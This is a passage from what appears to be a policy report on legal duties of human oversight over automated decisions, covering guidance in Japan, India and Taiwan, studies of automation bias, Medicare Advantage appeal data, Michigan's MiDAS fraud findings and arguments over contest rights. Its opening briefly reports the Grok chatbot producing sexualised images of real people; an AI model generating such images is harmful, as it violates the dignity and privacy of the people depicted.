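The Japanese government can pressure a company by asking it to change. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month, but regulators in several other countries were also pressing it, so it is hard to tell how much the Japanese request mattered.

Bad publicity can also hurt companies, and the ministries warn that businesses may lose opportunities and value if society considers their precautions inadequate. This threat is credible for a chatbot whose mistakes everyone can see, but much weaker for hiring software, because a rejected applicant rarely knows what happened.

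Procurement gives suppliers a more direct reason to follow official advice, because a supplier with poor controls could lose a government contract. In May 2025 Japan's government adopted a guideline for its own purchase and use of generative AI, taking the business guidelines into account. But this guideline covers only generative AI in government, so it would not affect a private employer's screening software.

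Someone harmed by a company's negligence can claim compensation under Japan's Civil Code, and a judge might treat some of the advice in the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company does. This would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system more than a rejected job applicant, who would have to show that proper human review would probably have changed the decision.

Japan may not rely on guidance alone. According to One Asia Lawyers Group, the government's second AI plan, approved in July 2026, commits it to continually reviewing the legal framework, including the promotion law.

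### India's people-first principle

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Under "People First", one of their seven principles, people should have final control over AI systems as far as possible, and human oversight is necessary for accountability. "As far as possible" gives companies a lot of discretion, and the guidelines have no equivalent of Japan's separate advice for developers, providers and business users.

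The ministry's most practical advice on oversight concerns loss of control. It suggests involving a person at critical decision points, but accepts that this is impractical where software acts very quickly, as in high-speed trading. In such cases, companies can use automatic checks and circuit breakers, which halt activity when it crosses a set limit. A circuit breaker can stop a trading program in a fraction of a second, but it would not help someone whose loan application software had misread.

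The government chose not to legislate because it believed existing laws, such as those on information technology, data protection and consumer protection, could deal with many of the risks. It did not rule out amending them where it found gaps. Another of the seven principles favours responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal.

The guidelines also recommend that companies give people a way to report harm, and propose that liability depend on a company's role, the level of risk and the care it took. If Indian law adopted the liability proposal, a company with good records of human supervision would be in a stronger position after an accident. Companies would then have a reason to follow the guidelines even without a fine for ignoring them.

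### The Reserve Bank's framework for finance

The seven principles came from a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, which published its framework for AI in finance in August 2025. Under "People First", the committee says AI should support human decisions and defer to human judgment. It made 26 recommendations, including that each institution's board approve an AI policy. It also recommended that before using autonomous systems for financial decisions, banks have strong governance that includes human oversight, especially for medium- and high-risk uses.

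The committee also recommended leniency towards a bank's first AI mistake if the bank had proper safeguards. This could encourage banks to install safeguards and report mistakes, though a customer harmed by the mistake would still need a remedy.

The framework is more specific than the ministry's guidelines, and banks have more reason to follow it, because the Reserve Bank licenses and inspects them. But it remains a committee's advice until the Reserve Bank issues directions. Its recommendation on human oversight does not seem to have become binding.

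Suppose a bank's software refuses a shopkeeper a loan because it confuses her with a defaulter of the same name. Even if the Reserve Bank made the recommendation binding, the bank might comply by having staff monitor the system, without anyone reading her application. Existing rules on digital lending would probably help her more. Lenders must have a grievance officer, and a borrower can go to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman if her complaint is unresolved after 30 days. But the ombudsman does not review a lender's commercial judgment, so she would do better to complain about the mistaken identity than about the refusal.

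Since 2025, India's securities regulator has gone further in one respect by making the firms it regulates responsible for the output of the AI tools they use. The rule is binding, but it lets each firm decide whether to have a person check the output.

### Taiwan's principle in a statute

Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025 that falls between guidance and a detailed law. One of its seven principles is human autonomy, which includes allowing human oversight. The act leaves ministries to set the duties for their own sectors, using a risk classification framework from the Ministry of Digital Affairs. It has no penalties for companies. A hospital or bank will therefore learn what oversight it must provide only from its own regulator, and one ministry may require a human decision where another only recommends monitoring. The advantage over Japan's approach is that ministries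 can cite a principle the legislature has already adopted.

### Testing the case for guidance

Supporters of guidance argue first that technology changes too quickly for legislation. The Japanese ministries point out that making and enforcing laws lags behind the development and use of AI, and that detailed rules might discourage innovation. Their record partly supports them, since they have revised the guidelines twice in two years and added coverage of AI agents without waiting for parliament. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 act before enforcing it.

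But the core advice on human oversight hardly changed between the last two editions. A 2025 law requiring companies to guard against automation bias would still be current. The technical details change faster, but a statute can leave those to a ministry, as South Korea's does. The footnote on agents is better evidence for the supporters' view, because a law requiring a person to monitor every system might soon be impossible to follow.

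The next premise, that existing laws already apply to AI, is true, and those laws can be effective. The appendix describes a Japanese recruitment service that used AI to predict which job seekers would drop out or turn down an offer. It closed after criticism of how it handled their personal information, including sharing it with third parties without proper consent. But that case concerned privacy, and neither Japan's nor India's data protection law gives people a general right to human review of an automated decision. An employer that obtained every necessary consent and kept accurate data could still let software reject applicants without human review.

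The argument also depends on companies following official advice, and there is little evidence that they do. The Reserve Bank's committee reported on a survey of 612 financial institutions, of which about 21% were using or developing AI. Among those, only 28% had a human-in-the-loop mechanism, in which a person takes part in the system's decisions. The survey came before the committee's advice, so it cannot show whether institutions followed it, only how much they would have to change to do so.

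By March 2026, 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese companies, had submitted reports under an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, according to Japanese ministries. These reports show that some large developers will explain their practices voluntarily, but they do not cover the thousands of employers and lenders that buy AI from someone else. Companies willing to publish a report are also probably more careful than average.

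Some companies may fail to follow the guidelines because they are long and complicated. Slides the two ministries presented in March 2026 record concern that the growing text must remain usable for local governments and small businesses that are just starting. The ministries provide checklists and worksheets, and in their *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) they tell companies to use only the worksheet items they need. Oh-Ebashi also describes a draft user guide and a chatbot. These should help small companies that want to supervise their software but do not know how, though they will not persuade companies that find supervision too expensive.

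The British regulator's findings on automated hiring suggest that binding law does not guarantee compliance either, but the regulator can order employers to change their practices and fine them if they refuse. The Japanese ministries already survey businesses about their use of the guidelines. They could learn more by asking how many companies have someone who can overrule the software, and how often that person does so.

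## Whether human reviewers correct wrong decisions

Legislators who require human oversight mostly assume that a person who looks at a decision will notice if it is wrong. They apply this assumption to two different tasks. A recruiter who sees the software's score before deciding has to judge whether to follow it. A reviewer who reopens a file after a complaint already knows that someone disputes the decision, and often has new information. Most of the evidence on the first task does not support the assumption. In the second, reviewers reverse many decisions, but few people request a review.

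### Checking the output before a decision

Automation bias can make people miss a problem because the software raised no alarm, or follow its incorrect advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both errors in aviation and monitoring work, and finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted diagnosis. In experiments that Ben Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, people struggled to judge how accurate an algorithm's predictions were. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews those and many other studies, and concludes that people usually depart from an algorithm's advice in the wrong cases.

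*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in hiring. Its 528 participants read résumés for 16 occupations and chose three of five candidates to interview. They picked White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The two groups were about equally qualified, so a manager who checked any single choice would have found little wrong with it.

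Professionals also readily followed a model's advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed. Some received advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They followed it as readily as others followed a "fair" model that ignored both. The fair model reduced gender bias, though not nationality bias, so changing the software did more than having a person check it.

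Training does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Consulting ChatGPT's recommendations was optional. For one group, the recommendations contained planted errors in three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Every doctor had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done worse.

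Experience helps reviewers catch wrong suggestions, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

AI advice can raise average accuracy even when people fail to catch its errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after they saw the AI's opinion when it was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong in about 74% of cases before its advice lowered average accuracy. A hospital could truthfully report that its staff were more accurate with the software, even though they did worse on the cases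 the software got wrong.

### Which errors people catch

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. They caught 82% of spelling-type errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. A recruiter would probably notice that software had misread a date, but might well miss that it had misjudged a job's relevance.

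Participants also rejected fewer figures when rejecting one took more effort because they had to enter the correct figure themselves. As a result, they missed more errors but spoiled fewer correct entries. Something similar could happen wherever staff must justify in writing a decision to override the software but not a decision to agree with it. A small bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference.

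In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. If reviewers with the same rates checked 1,000 decisions, of which 100 were wrong, they would catch 44 of the wrong decisions and object to 90 of the correct ones, so about two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken.

Reviewers can still accept many wrong answers when they are sent only the doubtful cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, much as South Korea's AI-Career example flags results below a threshold. The model was wrong on 76 of them. People who saw its suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. The threshold had selected the right questions for review, but showing people the model's answers removed much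 of the benefit.

### When review works better

These experiments may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares 13 studies and finds that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work. Many of the worst results came from online workers with no stake in the outcome. But expertise does not fully protect reviewers. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of medical research, finds that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly used artificial checking tasks and are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

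In a more encouraging study of real work, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors in a risk score they used to help decide which families to investigate, as Green acknowledges. They had the authority to disagree, and presumably knew things about the families that the score left out. But authority alone can make matters worse. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and that many treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

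Taking more time seems to help somewhat. Beck and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other factors, slower participants missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

Reviewers might also do better if they decided before seeing the software's advice. Green considers this promising, but the newer evidence is mixed. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), the timing of the advice did not significantly affect how often people agreed with wrong advice, perhaps because there were few such cases, but people who saw the advice from the start accepted more of the correct advice. The type of explanation may also matter. Green found that explanations often made people trust wrong recommendations, but explanations about fairness led to fairer parole decisions in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026).

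AI agents are harder to check because they take many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors in an agent's record of its actions. A clearer display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate.

### Reversals after a complaint

The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for care in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of those denials, but insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the decisions that were appealed.

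This could mean that many of the first decisions were wrong, or that the first requests lacked documents that doctors then supplied on appeal. In the second case, the insurer may have decided correctly on the information it had, although the patient still waited for care. KFF's data do not distinguish between these explanations or show which denials involved software.

The rate is also weak evidence about the denials that nobody appealed, because doctors probably appeal their strongest cases. Insurers overturned about 380,000 denials on appeal, or 9% of all denials. If every other denial was sound, only that 9% were wrong. If the unappealed denials were as weak as the appealed ones, insurers would have overturned 81% of all denials had everyone appealed. The true share of wrong denials is probably somewhere between 9% and 81%.

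Selection probably doesn't fully explain why so many Medicare Advantage appeals succeed. In traditional Medicare, patients and providers appealed an even smaller share of denials in 2022, 6.4%, yet only 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. The comparison is rough because traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for fewer and different services. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, the success rate ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, which suggests that insurers' practices matter too.

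### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used software both alone and with some human involvement, which allows a rare comparison. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's MiDAS system searched claimants' records for discrepancies, made fraud findings automatically and began collecting the money, including by garnishing wages. Simply failing to return a questionnaire led to a fraud finding, according to the federal appeals court for the region in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

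The agency later re-examined 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency found fraud | Cases re-examined | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

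The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 computer-only cases, which the Associated Press (2017) reported. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

Human involvement probably helped, though the agency may have sent investigators the stronger cases. Even so, 44% is a terrible result for a human check. Interim figures in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) help explain it. In 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. The investigators followed the same faulty rule as the software, so warning them about automation bias would have helped little. Another 15% of the reversals came after the claimant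 provided new information, which a careful investigator might have obtained by calling first.

Appeals corrected few of these mistakes, resolving only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total. The state auditor found that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Michigan now requires human verification before the agency can find fraud. That requirement alone might not have prevented the 9,900 findings in the table's second row.

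### Green's case against oversight duties

After surveying 41 policies on government algorithms, Green argued that a promise of human oversight makes officials and the public comfortable with software that agencies should not be using. In Green's view, an agency should improve or abandon a system so unreliable that staff must regularly overrule it.

Oversight can also shift blame to people with little power. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green would instead require an agency to justify its software in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and to win public approval before using it.

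*Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as purposes of oversight alongside correcting bias. An official can listen to a claimant explain why she missed a deadline, which has some value even if the official's decisions are no more accurate than the software's. But a reviewer who cannot change the system is still easy to blame unfairly for its mistakes.

Michigan's figures are a better reply to Green, because the cases with no human involvement had by far the worst record. But the figures are a stronger argument against removing people, which Green does not propose, than against Green's demand for evidence. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight but doubts that it could solve the whole problem. Agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then rely on the same staff to spot its mistakes.

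Green's alternative also has a weakness, because its written justifications would need an independent check. Canadian departments already publish similar assessments, but they fill them in themselves.

### What this means for legal wording

No study seems to have compared the effects of these laws' different wordings, so the evidence is indirect. It gives the least support to rules that only require a person to make the final decision, or that bar software from being the "sole basis" for it. In most of these experiments, people had the final say and still accepted many of the software's errors.

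Duties to train staff or make them aware of automation bias are better than nothing, but the Pakistani trial suggests they are not enough. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that responsibility for reducing the bias is divided unevenly between developers and deployers. Only the deployer, as the employer, can give staff enough time to act on a warning in the developer's manual.

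Rules that make a reviewer consult something besides the software's output are better supported by the evidence. Colorado requires reviewers to consider primary evidence, and California requires insurers' reviewers to consider the patient's history. Some of Michigan's reversals depended on this kind of information. Where people must request a review, the low appeal rates are a reason to prefer laws that require individual notice and make objecting easy.

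Neither kind of review is a good way to find discrimination or a faulty rule. For these problems, the evidence favours duties to test the system and compare results across groups. Colorado's 2024 act included such duties, but legislators later dropped them.

Several other rules might work well but remain untested, including Colorado's ban on AI assistance during a review, Iowa's requirement for a specialist and the EU's requirement that two people separately confirm a biometric match. Regulators could test them fairly cheaply by having companies slip known errors into their reviewers' queues and report how many the reviewers catch.

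## Individual challenge or operator control: two ideas of what oversight is for

Counting corrected errors measures only part of what human oversight can do. If a job applicant objects to a rejection, gets a proper hearing and still loses, the count does not change, but many lawyers would say the employer owed the applicant that hearing. Others would call the hearing a poor use of time if the same software was misjudging thousands of people who never objected.

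Under individual challenge, oversight protects a person's right to contest a particular decision that affects them. An organisation respects that right when someone who can change the decision considers what the person has to say. Under operator control, oversight limits a system's errors for everyone. The organisation's duty covers every decision the system makes, whether or not anyone complains.

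An organisation can do well on operator control and badly on individual challenge, or the reverse. A bank whose lending software is almost always right, but which gives no reasons and hears no objections, controls its errors but gives customers no way to challenge a decision. Another bank's software might get one refusal in five wrong, while its staff promptly fix every mistake a customer reports. Its customers can challenge decisions, but those who are wrongly refused and don't report it go without the loan.

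### The case for a right to answer back

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, start from due process, the American principle that government must give people notice and a hearing before it takes away their life, liberty or property. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who makes a serious decision about a person owes that person a chance to respond.
2. Companies as well as governments now make such decisions with software.
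3. Audits and impact assessments examine the system in general, and never hear from the person.
4. People therefore need a right to contest decisions, in addition to those general rules.

The first step is the most open to dispute, because constitutional due process binds the American government, not private employers. But a legislature can extend the principle to companies by statute, as Colorado has done.

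Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest decisions by whether they rest on precise rules or open standards, and by whether they emphasise procedure or give people substantive rights. Colorado combines these approaches. Its 45-day limit for finishing a review is a rule, "commercially reasonable" is a standard, and the right to have a wrong fact corrected is substantive.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* separates two reasons to let people challenge a decision. They may know something that corrects an error, and hearing them respects their dignity. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) adds a reason that applies even to good software. One lending rule may use an applicant's postcode and another may not, so the same person can pass under one and fail under the other. A rule that works for most people can still be wrong for someone unusual, who should be able to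 point this out.

A right to contest a decision helps only people who notice the decision, understand it and complain. Suppose software wrongly rejects 1,000 people, 600 notice that software was involved, 300 of them realise they can object, and 60 do. If reviewers fix 80% of the mistakes they see, the right helps 48 people. Legislators can improve the early steps by requiring individual notices in plain language, but they have less influence over who has the time and confidence to object. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a system in which elites get human attention and everyone else gets the automated process.

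### Huq's doubts about a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for such a right against the state: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the wider effects on society. Huq finds that none justifies a general right.

Huq tests the argument on Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check got facts about her wrong. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious employee looked into it. But Huq argues that a right of appeal would also attract people whom the software had correctly refused, and that a reviewer cannot easily tell them apart from people like Taylor. Who appealed would probably depend more on wealth, knowledge and social class than on the merits of the case. When a reviewer wrongly grants a benefit, someone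 who needs it more may go without.

Huq also argues that adding human judgment often introduces errors. From 2005 the US Supreme Court let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places. As for dignity, a welfare claimant may find it more humiliating to explain her life to a hurried stranger than to be assessed by a machine. Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* develops this into a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

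The sentencing example is weaker than it looks, because those judges gained discretion over every case, while a contest right reopens only the cases people dispute. Huq's argument also depends on good software, but Huq accepts that many government tools are highly flawed. Michigan's fraud software was one of them. Complaints are one way to discover that a system is badly calibrated, as Huq briefly acknowledges.

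Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the comparison itself. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so flawed human judgment does not by itself justify replacing humans. This is a good reason to want a judge who listens, but it gives little support for keeping a recruiter who spends four seconds on a file.

Huq's criticism applies more to the demand for a human than to the right to contest. Language models can now read an applicant's letter and reconsider a case, so the applicant can supply new information without a human reviewer. The remaining reasons to require a human reviewer are independence and accountability, which depend on the reviewer having the power to disagree. Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the European version of the right has achieved none of its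 aims, including accuracy and dignity. Adam-Prassl would instead involve people before, after and above the individual decision, which would draw on both ideas of oversight.

### The case for controlling the system

The argument for operator control is that many errors are visible only across thousands of decisions, and the organisation running the system has the records and controls to find and fix them, usually most cheaply. If the law makes it supervise the system, everyone benefits, including people who would never have complained.

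Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, want the law to regulate people and software as one system, and take no side on which of them should decide. They warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators who add a person to make up for software's inflexibility expect to get the best of both, but they may get a person who is too slow to keep up with the software and too poorly informed to correct it.

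Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a person might have. Correcting errors and stopping a failing system serve operator control. Giving reasons and protecting the dignity of the person affected serve individual challenge. Taking responsibility could serve either. A person may also be there to slow things down, help users deal with the software, keep a job, or simply show that the organisation has done something. The powers a person needs depend on the role. Someone who is there to take the blame needs none, but someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, and someone who explains the result must understand how the software reached it.

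People who operate a system can be blamed for its failures even when its design contributed to them. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The display showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong station had control. The US Navy initially charged the captain with homicide, and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise finds that failures are often outside the human's control, and warns against scapegoating them.

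Operator control also depends on the operator wanting to find the errors that hurt other people. An airline mostly does, because a crash is a disaster for the airline as well as its passengers. An employer has less reason to look for people it wrongly rejected, because a wrongful rejection hardly affects it as long as it fills the job with someone adequate. It also learns about bad hires because they work there, but never learns how well the people it rejected would have done. If it can choose what to monitor, it will probably watch for bad hires. A duty to supervise therefore needs to specify which errors count, and someone outside the company should be able to check.

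### One rejected application in five jurisdictions

Suppose hiring software scores an applicant 41 out of 100. A recruiter with authority to interview anyone sees the score, glances at the application for four seconds and rejects it. The last column of the table shows what would change if the recruiter had instead spent ten minutes reading the application and independently reached the same decision.

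| | Does the law apply? | What must a person do? | What can the applicant demand? | If the recruiter had read it properly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Probably, but the effect of a human final decision is unclear | Supervise the system; nobody has to reconsider this application | Perhaps an explanation; no guaranteed review | Probably no change |
| United Kingdom | Yes, on the regulator's draft reading | Review the case if asked, with power to change the result | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | The safeguards no longer apply |
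| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes, unless the employer disproves the software's influence | Review the case if asked, as far as commercially reasonable, without AI assistance | An explanation, correction of wrong facts and human review | The employer can probably escape these duties if it has evidence |
| California, from January 2027 | Yes, if privacy law covers the employer | Nothing, if the employer qualifies for the hiring exception | An explanation; otherwise also an opt-out or appeal | The regulations no longer apply |
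| Brazil, current law | Doubtful, because a recruiter made the final choice | Nothing | If the law applies, the criteria and a review, which software may carry out | The law does not apply |

The applicant does best in Colorado and the United Kingdom. Brazil's pending bill would also let the applicant contest the score.

A ten-minute review by a recruiter is better for the applicant in one way, since someone has read the application. But in the United Kingdom and California, it also ends the applicant's right to complain about the software's part in the rejection. The employer makes the first judgment about whether its recruiter did enough, so it may accept a four-second review too.

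### When a quick click satisfies the law or avoids it

Some laws require a person to take part in a decision, while others stop applying once a person does. Canada's directive requires an official to make the final decision at its higher impact levels. Brazil's data protection law covers automated decisions only when software makes them alone. A person who spends four seconds approving the software's output could satisfy the Canadian rule, and in Brazil the same approval could take the decision outside the rule.

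Either way, a recruiter who spends four seconds on each of 1,000 rejections finishes in just over an hour. Reading the applications properly would take longer, and so would letting the software decide and reviewing only the rejections that people dispute. A company that expects no inspection therefore saves the most by having a recruiter review every rejection superficially.

Software makers and agencies have this incentive too. Crootof and colleagues describe a US law under which medical software can avoid review as a medical device if its makers intend health professionals to be able to check the basis for its recommendations, even if none ever does. They add that putting a person in the process can also protect an agency from claims that its procedure was unfair and shift liability away from the software's designers.

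Legislators can respond by defining what the person must do, as California does with its three conditions. A click does not meet such a definition, but an applicant still needs to know that software was involved before questioning what the recruiter did. Legislators can also cover tools that merely support a decision, as Canada does, which catches more cases without anyone having to judge the quality of the review. Colorado's presumption puts the burden of proof on the employer, which has the records. Crootof and colleagues also suggest requiring companies to state what role the person has, with lighter scrutiny for a well-defended answer and penalties for refusing to answer or answering inaccurately.

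A simpler answer would be to separate the duties. The employer could owe notice and an explanation to every applicant scored by software, however carefully a recruiter read the file. It would also owe a second human review unless it could produce a record showing that the first was real. Having a recruiter simply click to approve a score would then spare the employer very little work. Careful employers would have to send more notices, but they would still have a reason to read applications properly.

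### Harm without an identifiable victim

Suppose 2,000 people apply for jobs, half of them over 40, and the two age groups are equally well qualified. Software ranks everyone, and the employer interviews the top 200. If the ranking favored neither group, about 100 older applicants would get interviews. Only 60 do, so older applicants lose about 40 interviews because of the ranking.

But nobody can say which 40 of the 940 rejected older applicants should have been interviewed. The other 900 would have been rejected anyway. If 5% of the 940 ask for a review, that is 47 people, of whom about two would be among the 40. Even a perfect reviewer would help only those two. A real reviewer, looking at a single application, would probably see a reasonable candidate who ranked below other reasonable candidates.

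The employer interviewed 14% of younger applicants and 6% of older ones, a gap that anyone comparing the rates would see. Operator control is better suited to this harm than individual challenge, but only if the operator compares the rates. It may prefer not to, since a record of the gap could help rejected applicants sue. The law would therefore have to make it a violation not to do the comparison.

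Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that an individual challenge can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. But the operator has to act on what it learns, and the Australian department behind Robodebt did not.

Legislators could also give groups a right to contest AI systems, and *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of it. A union or an association of older workers might, for example, demand the interview rates and challenge the ranking without first finding one of the 40. Brazil's bill would allow collective lawsuits, but a group right could be used earlier and cost less than a court case.

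Combining individual challenge with operator control need not take this employer much time. If 5% of its 1,800 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take about 23 hours. If an analyst also spent four hours a month comparing interview rates, that would add 48 hours a year. The total would be about 71 hours, while reviewing all 1,800 rejected applications would take 450 hours. Huq worries that individual reviews would use up resources needed for testing, but here they take less time than the testing. The worry is more serious for a benefits agency that has to hold long hearings for a large share of its claimants.

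A small employer that receives 40 applications and interviews four people learns almost nothing about age bias in the software's ranking from the fact that three of the four were young. The software vendor can compare results across hundreds of clients, so it would make sense for the vendor to test the ranking, for the employer to hear objections, and for each to tell the other what it finds.

Handling errors that affect many people would be the most expensive part of combining the two. If a reviewer finds that the software misread one applicant's foreign degree, it has probably misread others. Correcting only that case favours the person who complained, but reopening every similar rejection could mean reviewing hundreds of files, or tens of thousands for an agency such as Michigan's. A law requiring operators to look for similar cases after a successful challenge would make each complaint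 more costly for them, but would also help people who never knew they could complain.
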